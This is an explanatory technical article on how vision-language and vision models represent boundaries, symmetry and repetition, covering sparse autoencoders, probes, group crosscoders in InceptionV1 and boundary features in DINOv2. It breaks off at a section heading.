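# How vision-language models map boundaries, symmetry and repetition to words

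## Visual features, descriptive words and how the two are matched

Vision-language models (VLMs) are neural networks that process both images and text. People use them to caption photographs, search picture collections with written queries and ask questions about diagrams. The network represents an image only as lists of numbers, the activations of its layers, and interpretability research looks for recognisable properties in those numbers. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one such property. A descriptor is the word or phrase that someone attaches to a feature, such as "woven" or "oval". One question for this research is whether features for visual form, such as outlines, symmetry and repeated pattern, group together inside a model, and whether those groups line up with groups of descriptive words.

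### Two ways of joining images to text

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a modern VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets the two interact. The visual encoder is often a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector called a visual token. With squares of that size, a photograph 224 pixels on a side yields 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Attention heads in the transformer's layers then gather information from other positions and add it to each token's running vector.

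CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches whole images with whole texts. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the web and trained two encoders on them side by side, one for images and one for text. Both encoders end in a vector of the same length, so a picture and a sentence become two points in one joint embedding space. Cosine similarity measures how close they are. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) writes it as the dot product of the two vectors over the product of their lengths:

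cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. If a picture has the vector (3, 4) and the phrase "a striped vase" has (4, 3), their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A phrase with the vector (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0 with the same picture.

Training works on batches. A batch of N genuine pairs allows N × N pairings of an image with a text, of which N² − N are wrong, and training raises the cosine of the genuine pairs while lowering that of the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which means more than a billion wrong pairings per batch. For vectors scaled to length one, the loss that training minimises is

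L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(γ vᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γ vᵢ·tⱼ) ) + log( exp(γ vᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γ vⱼ·tᵢ) ) ]

where γ is a learned scale. One logarithm measures how well image i picks out its own text from the batch, the other how well text i picks out its own image. Everything here is relative to the rest of the batch. If captions seldom mention symmetry, or if other words already single out the right picture, the loss puts little pressure on the encoders to represent symmetry at all.

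The design remains in use. *Clipstral* (2026) presents a model from the French company Mistral that applies the same loss to a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs and reduces each image to a single vector of 1,024 numbers. Every model that the Mistral team evaluated on full images handled fine detail poorly, scoring within ten points of chance on a new test of small details in large photographs.

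The other widespread design feeds image patches into a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA from CLIP's image encoder and an open language model, Vicuna, and joined them with one matrix:

H = W · Z

Z holds the encoder's patch features, W is the trainable matrix, and H holds the resulting visual tokens, which have as many dimensions as the language model's word vectors. The language model processes these tokens and the words of a question as one sequence. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone on 595,000 captioned images, with the encoder and language model frozen, and then trained W and the language model together. For the chatbot version, they used 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates, without access to the pictures. Coordinates convey position and size, so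 any remark about texture or outline in these examples had to come from a caption or from GPT-4's guesswork.

Besides these two designs, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes models that learn by filling in masked patches or words, models that generate whole images or captions, and many systems that mix the approaches.

Visual tokens and words can share a sequence without being similar. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts containing a picture with prompts in which a caption replaced the picture. For each picture prompt, the researchers found its nearest neighbour among the other picture prompts, then looked up how that neighbour ranked among the caption prompts. Their score is near 0 when the two sets of neighbours agree and about 1 when they are unrelated.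 After training on images, agreement was strongest in the middle layers, around layers 16 to 22 in one of the models.

This alignment seems to run in one direction. In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave models Python code that draws rectangles and trapeziums and asked them to count each kind. The models did far better when they were given the finished drawing. Given only the code, the image-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral's language model did no better than their text-only counterparts, and their activations showed no more visual structure. The two studies suggest that image training moves representations of pictures towards those already learned from text, but changes little about how the model handles text. A VLM can therefore describe a shape in a picture without having a single shape feature for both pictures and text.

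### The properties of visual form

One picture can show boundaries, symmetry and repetition. An example is a flat, unshaded drawing of a barrel-shaped vase on a plain table that fills the rest of the frame. The vase is as wide at the foot as at the mouth. Seven dark bands cross it at equal intervals from bottom to top, each made of three thin dark lines.

A boundary is where one surface or object ends and another begins, such as the outline of a banded vase. An edge is a sharp change in brightness or colour between neighbouring pixels. The bands also have edges, although the vase's surface continues across them, and a detector of brightness changes responds to the bands as readily as to the outline.

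Figure-ground organisation assigns one side of a boundary to an object and the other side to the background. In an image of a vase on a table, the outline belongs to the vase, and the table continues behind it. The change in brightness along the outline is not enough to determine which side is the object, since a vase-shaped hole in the table could produce the same outline.

A pattern is symmetric if some movement leaves it unchanged. Let I(x, y) be the brightness at a point, measured from the centre of the vase. Reflection symmetry about the vertical midline means the left half mirrors the right, so I(−x, y) = I(x, y). Rotation symmetry means a turn of less than a full circle maps the pattern onto itself. A half turn does this for the vase, so I(−x, −y) = I(x, y). A vase with a narrow neck would keep its reflection symmetry but lose its rotation symmetry.

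Repetition is the recurrence of an element, here at a regular interval. If d is the distance between bands, then I(x, y + d) = I(x, y) across the painted surface. Self-similarity is broader and covers any resemblance between parts of an image, at the same scale or across scales. Two bands resemble each other at the same scale. One band also resembles the whole vase across scales, because enlarging the band shows evenly spaced dark lines like those on the vase.

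This drawing of a banded vase would make a poor experiment because it combines boundaries, symmetry and repetition. A feature that fires on it could be responding to any of them, or just to dark paint. Researchers need pictures that change one property at a time. For example, spacing the bands unevenly removes the regular repetition but keeps the left-right symmetry, while denting one side of the vase breaks the symmetry and leaves the repetition mostly intact.

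### Features as directions in a dictionary

An activation with two numbers is a point on a plane, and one with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Treating a feature as a direction means assuming that the activation moves further in that direction the more strongly the property is present. Researchers call the general form of this idea the linear representation hypothesis. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes it as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations.

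The directions do not come labelled, and there may be more of them than the layer has dimensions. Dictionary learning is a standard way to look for them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the problem as one of dense activation vectors that sparse combinations of unknown feature vectors are thought to explain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a combination:

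a = zD

Here a is the activation, D is the dictionary with one feature direction per row, and z gives the strength of each entry. Nearly all the numbers in z are zero.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its dictionary has three entries: (1, 0) for a curved outline, (0, 1) for a grid and (0.6, 0.8) for stripes. A patch of the vase produces the activation (3, 4). The strengths z = (3, 4, 0) reproduce it exactly, as three times the outline entry plus four times the grid entry. So do the strengths z = (0, 0, 5), since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). A common training rule is to minimise the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the sum of the strengths. The strengths sum to 7 in the first solution and 5 in the second, so the second gives the lower total and the patch is represented as stripes alone.

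Real dictionaries are larger than the one in the example, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used one with 16,384 entries for a single layer of Gemma 2, a language model from Google, and the reconstructed activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that dictionary entries do not consistently beat simple linear classifiers at detecting a chosen property. The autoencoder also does not name its entries. I chose the label "stripes" in the example, but in practice a person or another model inspects the images that activate an entry and proposes a descriptor.

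### Three claims that are easily confused

A feature cluster is a group of features that lie close together in a network's internal geometry. Claiming that features are close requires a stated measure, such as the cosine between two directions or how often two features fire on the same images, and a comparison with random or shuffled features. In the toy dictionary, stripes and grid have a cosine of 0.8, while grid and curved outline have a cosine of 0. The choice of measure matters because vases and tables often appear in the same photograph, so their features could fire together while pointing in unrelated directions. The definition doesn't involve words, so a network that has never processed text can have feature clusters.

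Descriptor clusters are groups of words whose vectors lie close together in a text space. A researcher can find them without any images by taking a fixed list of words, such as the texture adjectives of the Describable Textures Dataset, and computing the cosine between each pair of text vectors. The clusters reflect how people use words as well as how things look. For example, "symmetrical" and "asymmetrical" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors can lie close together even though the words describe opposite patterns.

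Evidence that a feature matches a word has to link that particular feature to that particular word. Closeness between features or between words isn't enough. If the labels "striped" and "gridded" were swapped in the toy dictionary, the two features would still be neighbours, and so would the two words, but both labels would be wrong. A feature labelled "striped" should fire on striped images and not on others, including images that weren't used to choose the label, and "striped" should predict its activity better than alternatives such as "gridded" or "high-contrast". A high cosine between CLIP's vectors for the vase and for "striped" doesn't establish a match, because it links the word to the whole image without showing which feature was responsible.

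A shared vocabulary demands more again: the same internal feature must respond to stripes in a picture and to a sentence about stripes.

### What probes show and what interventions add

Much of the evidence on features comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations to test whether they carry a property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its pitfalls. One pitfall is that the probe may learn the task itself, for instance by memorising examples. Researchers can detect this with a control task that uses random labels, and the difference in accuracy between the real and random labels gives a fairer score. Image probes can also take shortcuts. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) studied diagrams of coloured shapes joined by arrows. In pilot runs, they found that a probe could predict the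 target's colour from whatever colour was in the patch, without identifying the target. They therefore added diagrams that lacked the target, so that the probe also had to detect whether it was present.

Even a sound probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Researchers train the probe after the model, on fixed activations, and it can pick up information that no later layer depends on. If the rest of a network depended only on the first number of each activation, a probe could still recover the second number perfectly, even though changing that number would never alter the network's answer.

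An intervention tests whether a model uses a feature by changing an internal component and checking if the output changes as predicted. With a dictionary, researchers usually subtract one entry's contribution from the activation. If the activation is (5, 4), made up of 2 parts outline and 5 parts stripes, removing the stripes leaves (2, 0). If the model then stops calling the vase striped, and removing a random entry makes no difference, the stripes feature contributes to the answer.

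In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed that BERT, a language model from Google, can contain information without relying on it to predict words. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at 94%. A probe could also identify coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut word prediction from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result concerns one stage of the network.

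The same gap appears in VLMs. Qwen3-VL, the main model that Yoshida and colleagues tested, gave the direction of an arrow correctly 53.9% of the time (chance is 50%), although probes could recover the direction from its activations. In a test on the shape of a node (circle, square, pentagon and so on), they replaced activations with an uninformative average at the positions where probes could read the shape. Late in the vision encoder, this lowered accuracy by 55.7 points more than the same replacement at random positions. Late in the language model, it made no difference, presumably because the model had already used the shape information, although probes could still read it there.

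For probes too, a finding about boundaries at one layer may not hold at another. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information for segmentation, the division of an image into regions, builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply.

In a small study of true-or-false questions put to Gemma 2, Tiwari and colleagues compared the individual dictionary entries that a truth probe weighted most with those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Removing entries from the overlap flipped 13 to 27% of answers, while removing an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. Researchers have also used probe directions to steer models, so some directions do affect output, but a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether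 its direction does.

Studies of visual form test different links in this chain from picture to feature to word to answer. Several use vision-only networks: InceptionV1 (an image classifier), DINOv2 (trained on images without text) and BEiT (trained using a codebook of image patches). Researchers can find clusters of features in these networks, but they have to supply the descriptive words themselves. With CLIP, they can compare features and words in a single space. In VLMs built around a language model, they can look for words that match individual patches, or they can examine only the answers. Examining only the answers can be misleading, because a model may answer a question about symmetry wrongly even when one of its features represents the symmetry correctly.

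## Curve and line features grouped by rotation and reflection in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across a photograph in layer after layer. It then classifies the photograph into one of the object categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Around 2020, researchers at OpenAI sorted the 1,056 neurons of its first five layers into families by hand. They thought some families were probably real and many others merely convenient. Gorton tried to recover such families automatically in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (October 2024).

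### Families that people named

Curve detectors are the best documented family. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b. Each fires most for an arc at its preferred orientation. As the arc rotates away, that neuron fires less and another starts to fire. To check that the neurons respond to curves, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of these neurons had fired on them, and found that strong activations corresponded to curves. The team also drew artificial arcs, some of which pushed a neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average. One weakness was that barely visible changes in an arc's orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

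High-low frequency detectors respond to boundaries between fine and coarse texture, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found fifteen of them in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b. They are not strictly boundary detectors, because they also fire where texture changes within an object, for instance between the brushed metal of a music player and its shiny screen. However, of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections from this family, eight help to detect boundaries. Many later neurons respond in much the same way whichever side has the fine texture, so they could register a boundary without distinguishing figure from ground.

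Both families are sets of rotated copies. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this with the idea of equivariance. If f maps an image x to activations and g is a movement such as a rotation, f is equivariant when

f(gx) = g f(x)

In the equation, g rotates the image on the left side and rearranges the neurons on the right, so that the activation moves from one curve detector to another. Nobody designed InceptionV1 to do this for rotations, and the equation holds only approximately because some orientations have no dedicated neuron.

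Some of those gaps come from looking at single neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024), sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers found curve features that filled several of the gaps. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. The feature for both grew weaker as Gorton raised the sparsity penalty. A larger dictionary also gives researchers more features to sort into families.

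### One dictionary for 32 versions of an image

A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reads from and writes to several layers of a network. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Gorton's group crosscoder replaces the layers with transformed copies of one image. The transformations form a group, which means that combining any two gives another in the set, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Gorton used 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and a mirrored version of each, for a total of 32 transformations.

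For every ImageNet picture, Gorton picked ten positions, favouring those with strong activations and avoiding the outer part of the picture, where rotation causes edge effects. InceptionV1 then processed all 32 versions of the picture. In each version, Gorton recorded the mixed3b activation at the point to which the chosen position had moved. If one activation has n numbers, stacking all 32 gives a vector x of 32n numbers, in 32 blocks. The crosscoder must predict the whole of x from x₀, the block that belongs to the untransformed picture:

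f = ReLU(Wₑx₀ + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f holds the strength of each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W and the offsets b are what the crosscoder learns. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the dictionary vector of feature i, taken from W_d. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty.

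Each dictionary vector therefore also has 32 blocks. The block for a quarter turn describes what the feature adds to the layer's activation when the picture is turned by 90 degrees. Because the encoder receives only the original picture, an arc that opens upwards and an arc that opens to the left still need separate entries, which then have to be grouped.

### Comparing features after a turn or a flip

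Gorton's measure of similarity between features i and j is the highest cosine that any movement in the group can produce:

Sᵢⱼ = max over g in G of cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ))

Applying g to a dictionary vector reorders its blocks without changing the numbers inside them. A rotation shifts the blocks in a circle. A reflection swaps the 16 rotation blocks with the 16 mirrored ones and reverses the order of one set.

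In a small example with four rotations (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees), each block holds one number, the response of a neuron that prefers arcs opening upwards. For an arc that already opens upwards, the neuron fires only on the original picture, so the dictionary vector is (1, 0, 0, 0). An arc that opens upwards only after a quarter turn gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The ordinary cosine between the two vectors is 0, as if the arcs were unrelated. Shifting the second vector by one place makes it (1, 0, 0, 0), and the cosine becomes 1.

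For a neuron that prefers vertical lines, a vertical line has the vector (1, 0, 1, 0) because it looks the same after a half turn, and a horizontal line has (0, 1, 0, 1). The cosine between them is again 0 before the shift and 1 after it. No shift makes a curve match a line perfectly. The highest cosine between a curve's (1, 0, 0, 0) and a line's (1, 0, 1, 0) is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if both vectors describe the same neuron. Real blocks contain many neurons, and curves and lines can also differ in which of them they activate.

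Comparing the blocks within one feature's vector also shows the feature's rotational symmetry, without anyone having to look at a picture of it. In the vector for the vertical line, the first and third blocks are identical because a line looks the same after a half turn. Gorton plotted the cosines between all 32 blocks for three features of decreasing curvature. The curve's blocks matched again only after a full 360 degrees, while the line's also matched after 180.

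### How well the clusters match the named families

To display the similarities, Gorton used UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points so that close neighbours tend to stay close. It reduced the features to four dimensions with the group measure and then to two with ordinary cosine. The plot has distinct clusters that largely correspond to the families people had proposed for mixed3b. One cluster, "divots and corners" (a divot is a sharp curve that sticks out), ranges from angular to curved shapes.

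Gorton plotted the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer and found less obvious boundaries between families, although there was some structure within them, for example among the curve detectors. This is weak evidence that the crosscoder separates families better, because it comes from inspecting two-dimensional plots for one layer of one network, with no score for how well either set of clusters matches the hand-made families. Gorton also used different similarity measures, the maximum over rotations and reflections for the crosscoder and plain cosine for the autoencoder, so some of the improvement may come from the measure alone.

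A fairer comparison looks feasible using an earlier approach described in an appendix to the paper. That approach recorded how strongly each ordinary autoencoder feature fired on every transformed image, then rearranged those records in the same way as the blocks. This would measure both dictionaries in nearly the same way, but Gorton did not include the results. A baseline with shuffled blocks would also help, because the maximum of 32 cosines can never be lower than the plain cosine, so even unrelated features will look more alike under the group measure.

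If the network represents rotated curves in the same way, the measure will group them almost by design. The separation between curves, boundaries and other kinds of feature is more informative, and it is the part of the result that most needs a score.

People had named the neurons "curve" and "divot" detectors after studying images that activated them, and Gorton used such names for the clusters. The study therefore offers evidence that features cluster, but it doesn't show whether words for form would cluster in the same way. The "Divots and corners" cluster gives some reason to doubt that they would, because its features seem to change gradually from corners to curves, while English has separate words for the two. Gorton also didn't remove any crosscoder features to see whether the classifier's output changed.

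### One curve feature or many

The members of a curve cluster may not be separate features. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) re-examined InceptionV1's curves using a dictionary whose entries are blocks of directions instead of single directions. One 16-dimensional block stayed active for arcs at every orientation, while each neuron or ordinary dictionary entry responded to only a narrow range.

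As an arc turns, the activation in this block follows a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split the loop into circular motions that go round once, twice or three times per full turn of the arc, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. The motion that goes round twice returns to its starting point after a half turn, so it depends on the arc's tilt but not on which way the arc bulges. Fel and colleagues think this explains why the responses of some curve neurons found earlier repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360.

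Their percentages also show why plain cosine has trouble with curves. If Δ is the angle between two otherwise identical arcs, the average similarity of their activations, measured around the mean, is roughly

0.59 cos Δ + 0.18 cos 2Δ + 0.12 cos 3Δ

with the remaining 11% of the variance left out. At 22.5 degrees this comes to about 0.72, and at 180 degrees to −0.53. Two arcs that face opposite ways would look like strongly opposed features, although a half turn makes one into the other. Gorton's measure avoids this by trying the half turn.

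Training can push an ordinary sparse autoencoder to cut such a loop into pieces. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found on artificial data that an autoencoder can slightly lower its training loss by covering a continuous loop with many entries that each fire rarely. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders often represented curved structures in a language model as scattered local detectors, and correlations between feature directions were not always enough to regroup them. The number of curve entries in a dictionary may therefore depend on the autoencoder's training as well as on the network.

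Gorton's method can group separate curve and line features because the transformations, rotation and reflection, are known in advance. It helps less with the range of shapes between corners and curves, because no rotation or reflection turns a corner into an arc.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, criticise group crosscoders for their size, since with 32 movements every dictionary vector has to be 32 times as long. They instead keep one set of features for all orientations and learn a matrix M that approximates the effect of one step of rotation on the activations. Two steps are then M², so a finer set of rotations needs no extra storage. In a small convolutional network trained on drawings of shapes, the matrix explained 99% of the variance in the activations of rotated pictures, compared with 18% for the assumption that rotation changes nothing. For a vision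 transformer trained on ImageNet, the matrix explained 98% and the assumption of no change 95%, so rotation affected that model's activations much less.

Erdogan and Lucic scored their method instead of judging plots. On artificial data with known features, their method recovered the features more accurately than the alternatives, including group crosscoders, especially when there were many features. They also trained probes on only four dictionary entries to tell whether a given shape appeared in a given orientation. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.56 with an ordinary autoencoder to about 0.76 with their method. These results support building rotation into a dictionary, but they come from other networks and do not show whether Gorton's clusters match the named families.

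### Symmetry between features and the detection of symmetry

The ten curve detectors are symmetric as a set, because when the image is rotated, a different detector in the set responds to the same curve. Each detector fires on an arc in one orientation, even if the arc is the side of a lopsided jug, so none of them detects symmetry.

The line feature is easier to misread as a symmetry detector because its vector repeats after a half turn. It repeats because a line looks the same after a half turn. The letter S does too, but nothing in Gorton's results suggests that the line feature would fire on an S. The hatch texture detectors that Olah and colleagues mention respond to hatching, and they repeat after 90 degrees because hatching does. Olah and colleagues also traced a circle detector to a combination of curve detectors. It fires equally at every rotation, but it need not respond to a square.

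Group crosscoders test how a feature's activation changes when the whole picture turns or flips. They don't test whether a feature detects reflection symmetry within a picture. Such a feature would have to compare the picture's two halves, whatever shapes they contain. It would fire on a vase, a face and the letter A, but stop firing if the vase had a dent in one side. Other researchers have used CLIP for the separate task of finding a symmetry axis within a picture.

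## Boundary features that cluster without text in DINOv2

A cluster of boundary features needs a different test from Gorton's, because no rotation or reflection turns the outline of a rabbit's ear into the edge of a tower. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected features by their importance to particular tasks. They built a dictionary of features for DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, and looked at which ones matter most when a simple classifier divides a scene into regions.

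DINOv2 learns to match the outputs of a "teacher" copy of itself, both for the whole image and for patches hidden from it. It never processes captions, so any cluster of boundary features inside it formed without text.

### A dictionary made from real activations

Fel and colleagues studied DINOv2-B, which turns an image into 261 tokens of 768 numbers each. Of these tokens, 256 stand for patches in a 16 × 16 grid and one is a classification token for the whole image. The other four are registers, extra tokens that correspond to no patch and can hold information about the whole scene. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on these tokens from 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. The autoencoder has a dictionary of 32,000 entries, uses eight of them per token, and reconstructs more than 88% of the variance.

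Two autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different entries, and a cluster that disappears on the second run would mean little. Fel and colleagues therefore confined every entry to the convex hull of the real activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. If the only activations were (4, 0) and (0, 4), an entry could be (1, 3), a quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second, but it could not be (4, 4). Using every activation would be too expensive, so they summarised them as 128,000 cluster centres and set

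D = SC

where C holds the centres and each row of S holds one entry's weights. No entry can then point away from everything DINOv2 produces, although an average of two activations need not itself be one that the network ever produces. The constraint comes from *Archetypal SAE* (2025), in which it gave finer and better organised entries for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws than an unconstrained autoencoder did.

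### Scoring entries for a task

To find out which entries a task draws on, Fel and colleagues rewrote the task's classifier in terms of the dictionary. A linear probe with weights W turns activations A into outputs Y = AWᵀ. Replacing A with its reconstruction ZD gives

Y ≈ (ZD)Wᵀ = Z(DWᵀ) = ZW′

The matrix W′ = DWᵀ shows how strongly each entry raises or lowers each output. Averaged over all tokens, the outputs are E(Z)W′. Entry i's importance to output j is its contribution to that average, E(Zᵢ)W′ᵢⱼ. Because the outputs are linear in the entries, deleting entry i from the reconstruction would change the average of output j by exactly this amount.

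The toy dictionary from the first section had the entries (1, 0) for a curved outline, (0, 1) for a grid and (0.6, 0.8) for stripes. A probe with weights (2, −1) gives them W′ values of 2, −1 and 0.4. If their average strengths are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, their importances are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.4. Stripes rank above the curved outline, even though the probe weights the outline five times as heavily, because the average strength of stripes is ten times as high. An entry can therefore have high importance because it is common, even if it is only mildly useful. As with any probe, high importance also doesn't show that DINOv2's own layers rely on the entry.

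Fel and colleagues scored the dictionary for ImageNet classification, segmentation and depth estimation. According to the conference version of the paper (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the segmentation data came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with a class label for every region, and the depth data came from the NYU depth dataset. Classification used the largest share of the dictionary, and Fel and colleagues think this is probably because it has more independent outputs.

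### Fifty entries on the contours

When the researchers inspected the 50 most important entries for segmentation, they found that all of them fired in narrow bands along contours, on things as different as animal limbs, domes, rooflines and sea urchin spines. In a figure caption in the conference version, they make the weaker claim that "most" of the top entries follow boundaries. Both claims rest on visual inspection of heatmaps, without a score for how closely the entries follow hand-drawn outlines. The finding is still a little surprising because a segmentation probe's task is to classify each patch, not to trace outlines.

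The top 100 entries for segmentation also lie close together, with higher pairwise cosine similarities than entries drawn at random from the dictionary. Fel and colleagues then split the variation among these 100 entries into independent directions and ranked the directions by size. The sizes fell off much faster than for random entries, so a few directions account for most of the variation. In a two-dimensional projection, the top 500 segmentation entries traced an arc, while 500 random entries formed no visible pattern.

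Random entries are a weak comparison, though, because the probe selected the entries they are compared with. Suppose two entries each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same row of probe weights and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whereas two unrelated entries in 768 dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. Choosing entries that align with a probe therefore makes them resemble each other, whatever they respond to. Segmentation has many classes, and the effect would be weaker between entries that align with different classes. But the top entries for classification and depth were also more alike than random ones, as expected if selection were part of the cause.

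In the existing result, the entries a segmentation probe uses most are similar to each other and tend to follow contours, but this doesn't yet show that they are similar because they follow contours. A fairer test would choose boundary entries by their overlap with hand-drawn contours, without a probe, and then compare the cosines between them with the cosines between entries that follow something else, such as grass or sky.

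The autoencoder may also have produced some of the contours. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that an ordinary autoencoder treats each patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches leaves the training loss unchanged, so training doesn't favour one entry that covers a whole region over several that each cover part of it. On DINOv2-B, the strengths of ordinary entries varied more sharply between neighbouring patches than hand-labelled regions do. When the researchers added a training term that rewards agreement between neighbours, the best entry for each class detected that class better. With one type of autoencoder, the best entries' score rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a trained probe's score.

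Mencattini, Fel and colleagues note that the convex hull constraint does not solve this problem. They did not examine border entries, but their result suggests how such entries could multiply. One feature that covers a whole dome might be split into one entry for the middle and several for the rim. If so, a count of 50 border entries is a poor guide to how many boundary features DINOv2 has.

Researchers chose the word "border", just as they chose "curve" for InceptionV1. Other work matches DINOv2's patches to words, but Fel and colleagues did not compare the border entries with "outline", "rim" or any other descriptor.

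### Entries that fire everywhere except on the object

Fel and colleagues found that some of the most important entries for classifying rabbits, foxes and cats fire across the picture except on the animal. They called these "Elsewhere" concepts. A heatmap of one looks like a map of the background, so someone labelling entries from heatmaps might well call it "grass" or "background".

Masking shows why that label would be wrong. The researchers covered random parts of a picture, recorded how strongly the entry fired, and repeated this about 8,000 times for each explanation. The importance of a location is the average strength over all the masks that leave it visible:

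Γᵢ = E[ f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1 ]

Here x is the picture, m is the mask and f gives the entry's strength. The most important location was the rabbit. When it was hidden, the entry stopped firing on the grass, although the grass was still there.

Attention makes this possible, since a grass token can gather information from the rabbit's tokens. This may also help classification, because the classifier reads the average of all patch tokens together with the classification token. Evidence for "rabbit" therefore counts wherever it sits, and evidence spread over the background survives if something hides part of the animal. Fel and colleagues read the entries as a kind of negation, roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". The conference version allows a simpler reading, that the entries are evidence for the object that happens to be located outside it. The masking test is consistent with both readings.

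An "Elsewhere" entry comes closer to representing figure and ground than a border entry does, because it separates the object from its surroundings. A border entry may mark an outline without showing which side the object is on. But an "Elsewhere" entry makes this separation for particular classes of object, and a general feature for "ground" would also have to fire around an unfamiliar blob.

Two studies from November 2026 are relevant to interpreting background tokens in DINOv2, and neither uses a dictionary. In *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, Kumar and Jain (2026) encoded the same patches twice, once in the full image and once in a crop, and measured how much each token's vector changed. A larger change means that the token depends more on its surroundings. They compared background 4 to 16 pixels from an object with background at least 64 pixels away, at the same position in the image.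 In DINOv2-B with registers, the kind of model that Fel and colleagues used, the nearby background changed 20% more at the fifth of twelve blocks. The two models without registers showed almost no difference. The effect was close to zero beyond 16 pixels, roughly the width of one patch, and it weakened towards the output.

That confirms that objects affect nearby background tokens, but it hardly replicates the "Elsewhere" result. An entry that fires over the whole background would make near and distant tokens depend on the object equally, so comparing them would cancel out its effect. Some patches within 8 pixels of an object may also contain a little of the object, as Kumar and Jain acknowledge.

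*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) gives a reason for more caution, because it found that DINOv2-B's features carry a fixed spatial pattern of their own. The study used TokenCut, which splits an image's patches into two groups and draws a box around the likely object. When it applied TokenCut with DINOv2-B to 50 different images of white noise, the box did not depend on the noise. In photographs, the uncorrected features of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 often caused TokenCut to miss the object and box off a large part of the image along two of its edges. This happened in 34 to 58% of pictures in one collection, and in 3 to 17% after a correction.

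Fel and colleagues had found something similar in their dictionary. Three entries fired throughout the dataset and marked whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. A heatmap that seems to separate object from background may therefore partly show position. Masking the object guards against this, because the tokens' positions stay the same when the rabbit is masked.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether DINOv2 represents which side of a bare contour is the figure. Its images showed two textured or coloured regions divided by a curved line, so that only the curve's shape suggested which region was the figure. People tend to choose the convex side. A probe on DINOv2-L, a larger version of the model, reached 94.4% accuracy when trained on such images, but only 67.7% when trained on natural ones. The model's features therefore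 contain information about the figure side, but either a probe trained on photographs learns to use other information, or the information takes a different form in photographs. Fel and colleagues did not test whether any border entry changes when figure and ground swap sides.

### Texture transitions and opposed lines

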